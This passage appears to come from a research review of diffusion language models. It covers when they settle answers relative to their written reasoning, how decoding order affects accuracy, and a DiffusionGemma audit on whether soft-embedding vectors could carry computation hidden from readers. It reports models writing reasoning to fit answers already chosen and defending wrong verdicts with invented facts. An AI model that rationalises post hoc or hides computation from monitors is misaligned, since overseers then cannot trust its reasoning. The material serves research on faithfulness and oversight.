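But left-to-right models can also fit reasoning steps to a conclusion, and the reversal curse doesn't stop them. The curse applies to facts in the weights, whereas a model doing this already has the conclusion in its prompt or its activations. Haiku worked back from a hint without any bidirectional training. Ordinary text also provides practice, since newspaper articles follow their headlines and proofs follow their theorems. Some developers train the skill deliberately. *Imbuing Large Language Models with Bidirectional Logic for Robust Chain Repair* (2026) describes a method for training a left-to-right model to write the steps between the beginning of a chain of reasoning and a given later point. The aim is to repair faulty reasoning, but a model could use the same ability to justify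 an answer it had already chosen.

The reply convincingly shows that left-to-right models can write reasoning to fit an answer, but not how well or how often they do it. None of these experiments compared the two designs fairly, which would require training both on the same solutions, giving both the same wrong answers and checking which one's reasoning is more persuasive. A diffusion model also has more opportunity to fit its reasoning to an answer, because it can write the answer first, while a left-to-right model has to keep track of it internally until it has written all the steps.

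## Decoding records: when diffusion models settle their answers

To find out when a diffusion model settles its answer, researchers save the state of the canvas after every denoising step. These decoding records seem to conflict. In some, LLaDA reaches the right answer long before it finishes writing out its reasoning, while in others it doesn't settle the answer until near the end, even when prompted to give the answer first.

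### What a decoding record contains

A record can hold both the model's guess for each position, meaning the token it currently gives the highest probability there, and the step at which the sampler committed a token. In the example about three pens, the model's guess for the first position was "3" at step 1, but the sampler did not commit it until step 4. Researchers who track guesses will therefore date a token earlier than those who track commitments.

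Amador Díaz López (2026), in *From Denoising Dynamics to Endpoint Uncertainty in Diffusion Language Models*, defines S(t) as the share of the output's tokens that have reached their final value by time t, where t runs from 0 to 1. The area under this curve measures how early the output settled:

C = ∫₀¹ S(t) dt

Suppose an answer has two tokens, one of which becomes final at t = 0.2 and the other at t = 0.6. S is 0 until t = 0.2, then 0.5 until t = 0.6, and 1 after that, so C = 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.6. An answer that was complete at the start would score 1.

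LLaDA's usual sampler never changes a committed token, but some other systems can replace theirs. *Don't Settle Too Early* (2025) describes a model that wrote "making", later added the object "tests and estimators", and then replaced the verb with "developing". In blocks of 32 tokens, the model masked about 9 tokens again on easier maths problems and nearly 14 on harder ones. In such a model, a position is settled only when a token is committed there for the last time.

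A record of tokens doesn't show the computation inside a step. *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models* (Lu, 2026) compared the stability of predictions with what probes could read from the activations, how certain the model was, and how much re-masking a token changed the result. These measures changed at different times during the process. Throughout, probes could recover broad linguistic labels more easily than exact words.

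In *Fast & Faithful*, a small preliminary study, Aggarwal, Pathak and Gadde trained probes on LLaDA's activations to predict whether the model would get a word problem right. The probes were 63.9% accurate on average over the first half of the steps and 83.5% accurate at the last step. But LLaDA solved only 39.7% of the problems, so always predicting failure would be about 60% accurate on the same mix of problems, barely below the early probes' average. Other probes could not recover the numerical answer at any step, and the study did not test whether changing the activations changed the answer.

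### Right guesses halfway through

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding*, compared LLaDA's guesses in the answer positions with the correct answer at every step and noted when they first matched. They did this on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. By the halfway point, the guesses had matched in up to 97% of cases on GSM8K and 99% on MMLU. The figures vary greatly with the sampler:

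| Sampler on GSM8K | Matched by a quarter of the steps | Matched by half |
|---|---|---|
| Random positions, one block of 256 | 88.5% | 97.2% |
| Most confident positions, blocks of 32 | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| Most confident positions, blocks of 32, "Answer:" already on the canvas | 59.7% | 75.8% |

The highest figures come from filling positions at random, which is not how LLaDA normally generates text. The two samplers also used different block sizes, so the choice of positions alone doesn't explain the gap. With random filling, about half the tokens from every part of the solution are visible at the halfway point, possibly including a sentence that states the result. With blocks of 32, only the first half of the canvas is full by then. Placing "Answer:" near the end of the canvas helps because the model no longer has to determine where the answer will go.

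Li and colleagues also counted only replies whose final version contained the right answer, which leaves out every case where the model reached the right answer and then changed it. *Time Is a Feature* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) shows that this happens often. On GSM8K, with 128 positions and 64 steps, LLaDA's guess was right at some step for 80.5% of the questions, but its final answer was right for only 68.5%, so it ended up wrong on about one in seven of the questions it had got right at some step. On one problem, it had the correct answer, 25, at step 55 but ended with 2 at step 64. Some early matches may also be luck, since a model that wavers between several numbers has several chances to hit the right one.

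A correct early guess therefore differs from a commitment because the model can still drop it, and the researcher recognises it as correct only by knowing the solution. Prophet, the speed-up method that Li and colleagues built, is a better test because it doesn't use the solution. At each step, it measures the gap between the model's scores for its top two tokens in each answer position. Once the average gap is large enough, Prophet fills in every remaining blank at once. On GSM8K, it stopped after about 160 of 256 steps on average, and accuracy was 77.9%, compared with 77.1% for the full run. LLaDA thus typically had a usable answer with more than a third of the steps left. Prophet saved far fewer steps on programming problems, where the answer is the program itself.

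Prophet also makes the reasoning less informative. The tokens it adds in the final step cannot influence one another, so any working it fills in then cannot have contributed to the answer. In one problem, a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half as much white. Halfway through, the canvas contained "The answer is 3", while the calculation 2 / 2 = 1 was still masked. In the full run, LLaDA added that calculation later.

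An answer that settles early can still be wrong. Amador Díaz López ran four versions of LLaDA and Dream 20 times on each of 100 questions from four test sets. The 20 runs nearly always agreed on the answer when the output settled very early, but only sometimes when it settled late. Some of the unanimous answers were wrong, though, and on GSM8K alone the link between early settling and agreement was not statistically significant. Li and colleagues found that LLaDA's wrong answers on GSM8K mostly kept changing until the last fifth of the steps. In the reply about the glasses, however, the wrong total was in place early.

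### Asking for the answer first

Yu and colleagues tested prompts that require the answer to appear above the reasoning. A left-to-right model then has to answer before writing any reasoning, while a diffusion model can still fill in the reasoning first. They compared Qwen2.5-7B, a left-to-right model, with the diffusion models LLaDA and Dream, which generated 256 positions in 256 steps without dividing the output into smaller blocks.

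When Qwen had to answer before reasoning, its accuracy fell by up to 67% relative to its accuracy when it reasoned first. Yu and colleagues put LLaDA's largest drop at 14%, although their comparison of samplers includes a 17% drop, from 69.0% to 57.3%. On GSM8K, LLaDA answered about 55% of questions correctly under the answer-first prompt, and Qwen about 23%. LLaDA's advantage is specific to this format. When the models could reason first on ReasonOrderQA, a test set the team built for the study, Qwen scored 91.8% and LLaDA 69.0%.

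ReasonOrderQA has 1,000 problems at four levels of difficulty. Each hides three or four numbers in about 1,000 tokens of irrelevant text, in sentences such as "The secret key X is 42". The model must give the result of a formula, an explanation and a list of the numbers it found. The table shows LLaDA's results when it was prompted to give the answer first.

| Formula | Answer final, most confident first | Answer final, left to right | Guesses list the hidden numbers | Correct answers |
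|---|---|---|---|---|
| X + Y + Z | step 10.1 | step 10.0 | step 87 | over 95% |
| X + Y − Z | step 12.8 | step 10.1 | step 49 | about 55% |
| (X + Y) × Z | step 63.1 | step 11.9 | step 63 | about 35% |
| (X − Y × Z) × W | step 203.1 | step 13.4 | step 20 | 1 of 109 |

Yu and colleagues attribute the results in the first column to the model's confidence. LLaDA's average confidence in its answer tokens fell from about 0.99 on the easiest level to 0.55 on the hardest, so the sampler kept filling other positions first. When they made the sampler fill positions from left to right, the answer became final within 14 steps at every level.

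They conclude that LLaDA reasons before it answers, whatever order the prompt asks for. That fits the third level, where its guesses for the answer kept improving after it had identified the numbers. It doesn't fit the easiest level, where the answer was final at about step 10, when the canvas held only about ten tokens, and its guesses for the list of numbers were not accurate until step 87. LLaDA must have found and added the three numbers in its activations, so the explanation and the list contributed little or nothing to the answer. On the second level it also answered early, but was wrong almost half the time.

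A long delay before answering shows that the model was unsure, but not that it used the extra steps to work anything out. At the hardest level, LLaDA had identified the numbers by step 20 and left the answer blank for another 180 steps, yet it got only one problem right, and it committed to that answer earlier than to the wrong ones.

Delay also explains only part of LLaDA's advantage over Qwen. Under the answer-first prompt, LLaDA scored 57.3% on ReasonOrderQA with its usual sampler and 47.2% when it had to write from left to right, which prevents the delay. Qwen scored 29.4%. The rest of LLaDA's advantage may come from using the masked positions as working space, as *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models* suggests.

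### Problems that need several steps

*Beyond Surface Reasoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a conflict between writing in parallel and reasoning in sequence. A diffusion model can fill in many positions at once, but each step of a calculation often depends on the one before. The researchers examined the decoding order of two diffusion models trained for reasoning. Given x² + 2x + 1 = 0, a model could write the discriminant formula and the solution, x = −1, within the same few decoding steps, then fill in the text between them. On simple problems, over 47% of answers appeared in the first 30% of decoding steps. On complex problems, answers came later and the models wrote in an order closer to left to right.

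The paper supports this with a mathematical argument. In what it calls a serial task, a tiny change to an early step changes all the later ones. Guessing a late step directly from the first is then very uncertain, and a model can reduce its errors by going one step at a time. But the argument also has to assume that the model cannot do all the steps in one forward pass, a limit that Svete and Sabharwal's proof relies on too. An arithmetic problem has only one right answer, however many steps it takes, so a model with unlimited computing power would not be uncertain.

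Taking fewer denoising steps forces the model to guess more tokens at once. For replies of about 80 tokens on a canvas of 128, Chen and colleagues found that accuracy fell by over 10% with 64 steps and by about 40% with 32. Prompts that tell the model to make a plan or to split the problem into smaller parts often help left-to-right models. With LLaDA and Dream, they made the reasoning in the finished text look more orderly but lowered both models' average scores.

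### When the most confident token is the wrong place to start

Filling in the most confident tokens first works well if the model is confident only about tokens it has good grounds for. Kim and No (2026), in *The Confidence Shortcut*, tested this with long additions, where the correct order is known. Take 54,638 + 15,364:

- The units give 8 + 4 = 12, so the model has to write 2 and carry 1.
- The next three columns each add up to 9. With the carry, each becomes 10, so each gives 0 and passes the 1 on.
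- The first column gives 5 + 1 = 6, plus the carry, which makes 7. The sum is 70,002.

The first digit depends on the units column, four places away. A model that uses only the nearby columns would compute 5 + 1 with no carry, and may output 6 with high confidence. This shortcut usually works because a column of random digits adds up to exactly 9 only one time in ten. A model that checks three columns to the right will therefore miss the source of the carry only once in 1,000 digits.

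Kim and No gave LLaDA's base model 200 additions in which the carry had to travel through 28 columns. The model got 17 wrong when it filled in its most confident digits first and none when it started with the units. In 15 of the 17, it got the digit at the end of the chain wrong, where the carry arrives. On average, it gave that digit a probability of 0.96 while about half of the chain was still masked. Confidence is still a useful guide, since the model got more than half of these sums wrong when it filled in the digits in random order.

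Training can strengthen the shortcut. Some methods train a model on the partly filled canvases it would produce by following its own confidence. In small models trained only on addition, one such method raised the error rate on the longest chains from 0.8% to 9.2%. The model now often wrote the digit at the end of a chain before any digit within it. In all 751 such cases, it used the carry that the shortcut predicts. The digit was right in the 441 cases where that carry was correct and wrong in the other 310. The same model made no errors when it started with the units, so it could do the calculation, and the errors came from the order in which it wrote the digits. On Sudoku, however, the same method raised the share of blank cells filled correctly from 62.9% to 75.3%, presumably because a digit the model is confident about there is often one that the rest of the grid already determines.

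Ordinary word problems show a similar weakness. Makarov, Xu and Kang (2026), in *Fast at the Frontier, Wrong at the Fallback*, traced every choice that four diffusion models made as they filled in their answers. The sampler fills in every position where the model's confidence is at least 0.9. If no position qualifies, it is forced to fill in the most confident one. These forced choices made up 11% to 35% of all choices but started 61% to 72% of the failures that writing from left to right would have avoided. The forced choice was often a premature end-of-text marker.

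Makarov and colleagues also measured the effects of order and parallel writing separately. On GSM8K, committing one token per step instead of several changed accuracy by at most two points, while filling in the leftmost blanks first improved it by 3 to 46 points, depending on the model and settings. This is compatible with the large losses that Chen and colleagues found with few steps, because a fixed number of steps forces the model to commit low-confidence tokens, whereas a threshold lets it commit several tokens together only when its confidence in each is high.

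### Difficulty, sampler and training history

Differences in difficulty explain much of the apparent conflict between early and late answers. Diffusion models tend to settle an answer early when they can compute it in a few forward passes, as with the robe or the sum of three numbers. This matches the results for DeepSeek-R1, where probes could read the answer immediately on recall questions but not on hard science questions. However, the model delays an answer because it lacks confidence, and it can be confident even when a problem is hard. A long carry chain is hard, but the digit at its end looks easy, so the model commits it too early. The answer can also come before the reasoning on harder problems. Yeom and colleagues found that LLaDA wrote most of its working after the answer on MATH, a set of competition problems, when the canvas was short.

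The sampler can affect when a model settles its answer as much as the problem does. Filling in tokens in random order, using large blocks and supplying "Answer:" in advance all make early answers more likely, while small blocks delay them. The same model can therefore produce one record that looks like reasoning and another that looks like post-hoc justification, so a figure such as 99% means little without the settings used to produce it.

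Training history explains some of the differences between models. Dream's developers started from a left-to-right model. Yu and colleagues found that Dream's accuracy on GSM8K fell by about 46% under the answer-first prompt, much more than LLaDA's. On MATH, where the answer came at the end of the reply, Yeom and colleagues found that Dream usually settled the answer after the reasoning. A lasting tendency to write from left to right would explain both results, since it helps when the prompt puts the reasoning first and hurts when the answer comes first.

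## Interventions on diffusion models: changing the order or the reasoning

Decoding records show when a diffusion model commits to its answer, but not whether committing later would have changed the answer. To find out, researchers make the model fill in its canvas in a different order, or edit the reasoning on the canvas, and check whether the answer changes.

### Committing near the left edge

Yeom and colleagues compared LLaDA's ordinary sampler, which can commit a token anywhere on the canvas, with a rule they call frontier gating. The frontier is the leftmost position that is still masked. Under the rule, the sampler can commit a token at position i only if

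i < f + w

where f is the position of the frontier and w is a fixed width, normally 16. The model, the prompt and the number of tokens committed per step stay the same.

In the example about three pens, a width of 3 would have limited the sampler to positions 1 to 3 at first. It could not have filled in the answer in position 8 until positions 1 to 5, which hold the calculation "3 × 2 = 6", were full.

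The team judged the order of each response by what they call the order gap, the measure already applied to the pen example. The gap is negative when a response is answer-first.

LLaDA answered 1,069 GSM8K questions with each of two prompts. One prompt only specified how to state the final answer, and the other also said "Let's think step by step". With the ordinary sampler, the added sentence raised the share of answer-first responses from 15.9% to 24.5%. An instruction meant to make the model reason before answering therefore made it answer first more often. It also made the choice of sampler matter more:

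| Prompt | Ordinary sampler | Frontier gating |
|---|---|---|
| Answer format only | 76.9% | 82.5% |
| With "step by step" | 74.3% | 83.2% |

Gating improved accuracy by 3.3 points more with the added sentence than without it. The difference was 7.7 points on an earlier set of 247 questions, but the team developed its analysis on those questions, so 3.3 points is the better estimate.

With the format-only prompt, gating corrected 59.5% of the errors in which the ordinary sampler had produced the answer first, and 16.4% of its other errors. This suggests that committing to an answer early caused many of the answer-first errors, but the two groups of questions may also differ in other ways.

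Difficulty is one such difference. The share of answer-first responses rose from 4.5% on the GSM8K problems with the fewest steps to 41.1% on those with the most, while the timing of the answer changed little. A harder problem probably needs more working, which takes longer to write, so an answer committed at the same point comes before more of the working. This need not contradict the finding that diffusion models settle easy answers early, because the order gap measures the answer's timing relative to the reasoning.

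### Backfill and the length of the canvas

Early answers were much more common on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. With a canvas of 512 positions, LLaDA-8B typically committed its answer 23% of the way through the run, while the median reasoning token came at 50%. 73.9% of its responses were answer-first. With frontier gating, no responses were answer-first, and accuracy rose by 8.1 points.

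Yeom and colleagues also varied the canvas length and tested two more models, Dream and LLaDA-1.5 (a version of LLaDA trained further on preferences). The table shows the median share of reasoning that was backfill, which the model committed after the answer, and how many points gating added to accuracy.

| Canvas | LLaDA-8B backfill | Gain | LLaDA-1.5 backfill | Gain | Dream backfill | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
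| 256 | 80% | 9.3 | 84% | 13.0 | 2% | 3.2 |
| 512 | 77% | 8.1 | 80% | 6.9 | 2% | 2.4 |
| 768 | 46% | 1.2 | – | – | – | – |
| 1,024 | 2% | 0.4 | 6% | 4.9 | 1% | 5.3 |

On the two shorter canvases, the LLaDA models filled only 15% to 22% of the positions with reasoning before they committed the answer. They used most of the remaining space for text that could no longer change the answer. With gating, LLaDA-8B scored 29.6% on a canvas of 256 positions, slightly more than the 27.5% it scored without gating on a canvas twice as long.

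The medians make the longest canvas look safer than it is. LLaDA-8B's responses have either almost no backfill or a lot, and a longer canvas raises the share with almost none. The share of responses with less than 10% backfill rose from 4.1% at 256 positions to 57.3% at 1,024, but the other 42.7% at 1,024 still had a substantial amount.

Dream had almost no backfill at any length, so gating had little to prevent. Dream's gain from gating at 1,024 positions came mostly from 54 responses that, under the ordinary sampler, filled the whole canvas and were all wrong. Without such responses, none of Dream's three gains was clearly different from zero. Dream usually reasons first, perhaps because it began as a left-to-right model, but it also differs from LLaDA in design and training data.

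Delaying the answer further didn't steadily improve accuracy either. Yeom and colleagues tried gating widths from 1 to 128 on LLaDA-8B. All beat the ordinary sampler, but the differences between widths were too small to distinguish. Gating also had no measurable benefit on two sets of programming problems, where the code is itself the answer and the model can't easily commit to it before doing the working.

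### Delaying only the answer

Frontier gating changes when most of the tokens on the canvas can commit, so its gains might not come from the timing of the answer. Yeom and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment that delayed one token at a time. They converted 640 GSM8K questions to multiple choice with four options. The canvas had 280 positions for reasoning, followed by "Final answer:" and a single position for the answer letter.

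In one condition, the sampler could not commit the answer letter until step 140, halfway through the run. In another, it had to delay a reasoning token for just as long. The researchers chose the token that would otherwise have been committed closest in time to the answer. If delaying any early token helped, the two delays should have had the same effect.

| Model | No delay | Reasoning token delayed | Answer delayed |
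|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 86.7% | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 87.5% | 88.4% | 90.6% |
| Dream | 55.3% | 55.8% | 69.7% |

Accuracy was 2.5, 2.2 and 13.9 points higher when the answer was delayed than when a reasoning token was delayed. The experimenters chose which token to delay, so this is better evidence than the GSM8K comparison that committing to an answer early itself lowers accuracy. Delaying the answer changed 18.0% of Dream's answers from wrong to right and 3.6% from right to wrong.

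Yeom and colleagues warn against applying these figures to ordinary responses, because the reserved slot changed the models' behaviour. LLaDA-8B committed the answer letter 2% of the way through the run, and Dream did so at 0.7%. On MATH-500, they committed their answers at 23% and 42%, respectively. Dream normally reasons first, but it answered almost immediately when the canvas contained a place for the answer. The task was also different, so the slot may not be the only reason for the change.

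The experiment also can't show why the answer's position matters. It may matter because the answer closes the problem, or just because the answer is an unusually influential token. Delaying other influential tokens would help distinguish these explanations. Dream's large gain doesn't show that it is the most prone of the three models to answering prematurely, since it started with far more errors to correct. Yeom and colleagues could not explain why Dream did so badly without a delay.

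### Other rules for the order of writing

A sampler can also discourage early answers without forbidding them. Kim, Kang and Choi (2026), in *Thinking Diffusion*, studied diffusion models that read images as well as text. One of them, LaViDa, produced its answer before step 7 of 32 in over 30% of cases on a canvas of 64 positions. Their method reduces the model's confidence C in each token according to its position and the stage of the run:

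C′ = C · [1 − γ(1 − τ) · r]

Here γ sets the strength of the penalty, τ is the fraction of the run completed, and r runs from 0 at the left end of the canvas to 1 at the right end. At the first of the four steps in the pen example (τ = 0.25), with γ = 0.8, the penalty lowers the confidence in the final "6" from 0.93 to 0.37. The "3" in position 1 stays at 0.5 and now ranks above it. The penalty fades as the run goes on. It raised LaViDa's accuracy by 0.5 to 2.1 points on four sets of questions about images.

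One rule that Makarov and colleagues tested commits only an unbroken run of confident tokens starting at the frontier. If the token at the frontier isn't confident enough, the sampler commits that one alone. The rule slows sampling only slightly, because models rarely assign high confidence to tokens far to the right. In 34 settings, it committed at least 92% as many tokens per forward pass as the ordinary sampler.

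It also raised accuracy on GSM8K, but not always by making the model reason before answering. The table compares it with a rule that only stops the model from committing end-of-text markers ahead of the frontier. Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion and Fast-dLLM v2 are two other open diffusion models.

| Model and window | Ordinary sampler | End markers restricted | Frontier only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, 256, first prompt | 50.6% | 54.0% | 71.6% |
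| LLaDA, 256, second prompt | 35.5% | 57.4% | 82.3% |
| Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion 3B, 128 | 79.1% | 86.2% | 87.6% |
| Fast-dLLM v2, 128 | 79.4% | 79.5% | 85.4% |

Nearly all of the Nemotron model's gain came from no longer cutting replies short. This doesn't explain the gains Yeom and colleagues found, because they suppressed early end markers in their main experiments. Without this suppression, 90.8% of LLaDA's replies on GSM8K gave an answer with almost no text before it.

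For two of the models, Makarov and colleagues also took failed replies, found the first step at which each one departed from a left-to-right version, and changed only that step. This repaired 7 to 39 percentage points more of the failures than changing a similar earlier step, which suggests that a single badly placed commitment can make a reply fail.

A better order helps most when the model's accuracy is low to begin with. Aman (2026), in *LogicDiff*, trained a small classifier to predict the logical role of each masked position and had LLaDA fill them in logical order. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 22.0% to 60.7% when the prompt contained no examples. With eight worked examples in the prompt, the ordinary sampler already reached about 70% and the method added nothing. Decoding in blocks also delays answers, but it can make the model commit too soon to uncertain tokens at block edges. *Deferred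 Commitment Decoding for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) delays committing to these tokens until more context is available, which improved accuracy by 1.73% on average.

Letting a diffusion model generate text in any order affects its reasoning as well as its answer. In *The Flexibility Trap*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that diffusion models tend to skip words they are unsure about, such as "Therefore" and "Since", and fill them in after the text on both sides is written. By then the model is only finding a word to link two finished pieces of text, not choosing where the argument goes next. A reader therefore can't assume that a "Therefore" marks the point where the model drew its conclusion.

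On a single attempt, free order within blocks of 32 tokens often did as well as left-to-right order or better. But free order made repeated attempts less varied. When LLaDA tried each problem in a programming set 1,024 times, it solved 21.3% of the problems only in left-to-right order and 0.6% only in free order.

### When waiting makes the answer worse

Delaying the answer can also reduce accuracy. In *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, Devasier (2026) had LLaDA check 500 factual claims from the web. The prompt supplied the evidence, and the model had to give a verdict (supported or refuted) with a justification of about 48 tokens.

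LLaDA settled its verdict within the first few steps whichever part the prompt asked for first. Its accuracy was 86.2% with the verdict first and 89.0% with the justification first. Devasier then blocked the verdict until the model had written a given share of the text:

| Share written before the verdict | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 86.2% |
| 25% | 86.6% |
| 50% | 79.2% |
| 75% | 73.8% |
| 90% | 71.9% |

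The shortest delay probably made no difference because the first 10 to 16 tokens were mostly formatting. With longer delays, the model often favoured the correct verdict at first, then switched to an incorrect one as the justification grew. Devasier calls this refinement drift and attributes it to errors in the justification that gradually outweigh a correct first judgement.

Devasier ran two further tests of how the verdict and the justification affect each other. The first fixed the wrong verdict on the canvas and let LLaDA write the justification. Another language model classified 44% of the justifications as contradicting that verdict and supporting the right one. It classified the other 56% as defending the wrong verdict, mostly with faulty logic or invented facts.

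Devasier then put these justifications on the canvas, masked words that would reveal the verdict, such as "true" and "refuted", and had LLaDA fill in only the verdict. Its accuracy was 57.3%, compared with 97.1% with justifications written by people. For example, LLaDA rejected the true claim that Amy Coney Barrett joined the US Supreme Court on October 26, 2020, when given its own forced justification, which contained an invented confirmation date of September 26.

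Accuracy with the flawed justifications was 17.2% on supported claims and 73.4% on refuted ones. Devasier suggests that refutations still contain revealing words such as "hoax" after the masking, while supporting text becomes vague, and that LLaDA tends to label a claim false when the text contains little evidence. The two rates imply that about 71% of the claims were refuted, so a model that rejected every claim would have scored about 71%. LLaDA scored only slightly higher than that after the longest delay. Some of the decline may therefore come from a general tendency to reject claims rather than from particular errors in the justifications.

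These justifications can act as either rationalization or reasoning. In an ordinary run, the verdict settles before most of the justification appears, so most of that text can't have produced it. But if the justification is already in place while the verdict is still open, the model uses it, even when the justification is wrong. Left-to-right models behaved similarly when researchers replaced their reasoning with text that implied the opposite answer.

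The results probably differ from those in mathematics because the written steps add less here. LLaDA could judge most claims directly from the evidence in the prompt, so a short justification mainly added a chance of error. A multi-step mathematics problem benefits more from delaying the answer.

### Random tokens in DiffusionGemma's reasoning

An experiment on DiffusionGemma tested whether early answers depend less on the reasoning. The researchers used a small set of problems of four kinds: puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, counting, hard arithmetic, and chains of operations that each use the previous result. They replaced part of the model's reasoning with random tokens and held these in place at every denoising step, so the model couldn't repair the text. They measured how often the answer changed, compared with runs in which they held the model's own reasoning in place.

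DiffusionGemma can revise its tokens, so the researchers counted an answer as settled at the step after which it stopped changing. Answers tended to settle before the reasoning if the random tokens left them unchanged, and after it if the random tokens changed them. Late answers and answers highly sensitive to random tokens were both more common on problems that other language models had rated as difficult.

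This pattern would make a decoding log useful to an overseer, since an early answer would be a warning that the reasoning may not have contributed to it. But the evidence is limited. With so few problems, each kind of problem strongly influences the correlations. Difficulty might also cause both effects without any direct link between them, because a model can solve an easy problem again from the prompt alone, regardless of when it first settled on the answer. Random tokens are also such unusual input that they may disrupt some answers for reasons unrelated to the content of the reasoning.

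### Whether a later answer makes the reasoning faithful

Decoding rules can reliably make a diffusion model write its answer last, but the model may still settle on that answer earlier. In *Two Clocks in Diffusion MLLMs*, Kim and Choi (2026) gave LaViDa a set of visual search questions and recorded how much of the text before the answer was still unwritten when the model's guess for the answer stopped changing. The share was 89.4% with one block of 128 positions, but only 1.7% with blocks of 8.

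Short blocks also change what the log records, so this result doesn't establish that they are a nearly complete fix. The sampler doesn't reach the answer's block until the end, so the log contains no earlier guesses for the answer. It would look the same even if the activations already favoured the final answer at step 6. Overall accuracy fell from 41.9% to 39.8% because fewer replies contained a readable answer. Among the replies that did, accuracy rose from 41.9% to 43.4%. Neither change shows whether LaViDa used what it had written.

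*The Answer Is Not the State* (Liao and Li, 2026) tested how a diffusion model's earlier reasoning affects its answer. Dream, LLaDA and iLLaDA answered 150 multiple-choice questions that required combining several facts. Each run had 32 steps, but the necessary evidence was added to the canvas only at step 20, after the models had committed to their answers. Without further changes, they scored 41.3%. Liao and Li then erased part of the canvas at step 24 and let the models fill it in again. Erasing only the answer raised accuracy to 55.6%, while erasing the reasoning as well raised it to 96.7%, because the old reasoning had kept the models from using the new evidence.

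They also swapped in reasoning that the same model had written for the same question when given the opposite evidence. The swapped-in reasoning lowered accuracy from 70.4% to 54.0% when the evidence on the canvas was correct, and raised it from 29.1% to 48.2% when the evidence was false. Intact reasoning moved the answers about 28 points further than the same tokens in scrambled order, so the models were responding to more than individual words.

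An answer that a diffusion model fills in after the reasoning can therefore depend heavily on that reasoning, though the extent varies with the model and the format. When the models wrote a short answer instead of choosing an option, erasing the reasoning as well as the answer added 46 points for LLaDA and 63 for iLLaDA, but only 1 for Dream.

Reasoning can determine a model's answer and still mislead readers about where that answer came from. In the runs with late evidence, the models had probably written some of the reasoning to fit their first answer. When the researchers erased only the answer, the models could rebuild it from that reasoning. In a log of the final commitments, complete reasoning would appear before the answer, even though an earlier answer had probably shaped that reasoning.

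The studies of decoding rules measured accuracy and timing, so they can't rule this out. A better test would plant a hint in the question and check whether a model mentions it more often when a decoding rule makes it answer last. Results for left-to-right models give little reason to expect a large improvement. Claude 3.7 Sonnet always writes its reasoning before its answer, yet it usually didn't mention the hints that had changed its answers.

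## An audit of a released system: DiffusionGemma

In June 2026, the month Google released DiffusionGemma, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an audit of the model. They gave it hint tests but didn't vary the order in which it wrote. They compared it with Gemma 4 26B A4B, the left-to-right model that Google converted into DiffusionGemma. The two share most of their design, so this is a closer comparison than one between LLaDA and Qwen. Google was examining its own product, but other researchers have since repeated and extended part of the work.

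### What passes between denoising steps

DiffusionGemma starts each canvas of 256 positions with random tokens. At each denoising step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary at every position, and the sampler draws a candidate for each position. The sampler ranks the positions by entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over tokens. Starting from the lowest entropy, it keeps as many candidates as it can while the entropies of the kept positions, excluding the highest, add up to no more than 0.1. The remaining positions get new random tokens. If five positions had entropies of 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.4 and 0.9, the sampler would keep the first four, because the first three add up to 0.09, and replace the fifth. The sampler repeats this selection at every step, so it can later replace a token it kept.

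A random token carries no information, so if the model passed on only the canvas, it would lose its guesses for every uncertain position. DiffusionGemma therefore also passes on a vector, a list of numbers, for each position:

s = Σᵥ p(v) · e(v), where p(v) = exp(ℓᵥ/τ) / Σᵤ exp(ℓᵤ/τ)

Here ℓᵥ is the model's score for token v, and e(v) is the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. The temperature τ falls from 0.8 to 0.4 during the run, so the most likely tokens get increasing weight. The result is called a soft embedding.

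Suppose the model gives "9" a probability of 0.6 and "8" a probability of 0.4, and their embeddings are (2, 0) and (0, 1). The vector is then (1.2, 0.4). The canvas holds only one token in that position, but the vector reflects both candidates and their probabilities. At the start of the next step, a small network processes the vector, and the model adds the result to the embedding of the token on the canvas.

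The sampler allows up to 48 steps but usually stops after 12 to 16, once the average entropy is very low and the most likely tokens have stopped changing. The model then adds the finished canvas to its context as ordinary text and starts the next one, with no vectors carried over.

### How much computation the vectors could hide

DiffusionGemma's longest chain of unreadable computation (its opaque serial depth) ends after one step if these vectors count as readable, but otherwise it can run through every step of a canvas.

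| Model | Upper bound on depth | Compared with Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, vectors readable | 23,571 | 1.1 times |
| DiffusionGemma, vectors unreadable | 608,016 | 28.6 times |

The last row assumes the maximum of 48 steps. Engels and colleagues estimate that the usual depth is about a third of the depth at 48 steps. If depth rises steadily with the number of steps, 12 to 16 steps would give roughly 8 to 10 times the depth of Gemma 4.

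These bounds come from an automatic calculator that counts some operations unnecessarily. Both models send each token to a few of 128 specialised subnetworks, and the calculator counts the sorting that groups tokens by subnetwork, even though this sorting only saves time. This probably explains why Gemma 4 31B, a larger model, has a bound of only 13,750. The ratios are therefore approximate, but the gap between 1.1 and 28.6 is far too large for the overcounting to matter.

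### Reducing the vectors to a few tokens

Each vector is a weighted average of known embeddings, but the average covers about 262,000 tokens. In principle, a model could store information unrelated to the text in tiny differences between the probabilities of unlikely tokens.

Engels and colleagues tested this by erasing those differences. In one version, they kept the probabilities of the k most likely tokens at each position and spread the remaining probability evenly over all the other tokens. In another, they did the same but kept the probabilities of all tokens at or above a threshold p. If the model had given "9" a probability of 0.6, "8" 0.3 and thousands of other tokens the remaining 0.1, a threshold of 0.03 would preserve the probabilities of "9" and "8" and make those of all the other tokens equal.

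They did this at every position and step while the model worked on programming problems, competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. With k = 8 or p = 0.03, the model scored as well as it did with intact vectors. A threshold of 0.03 leaves at most 33 tokens per position, so the model didn't need the fine detail in its vectors for these tasks.

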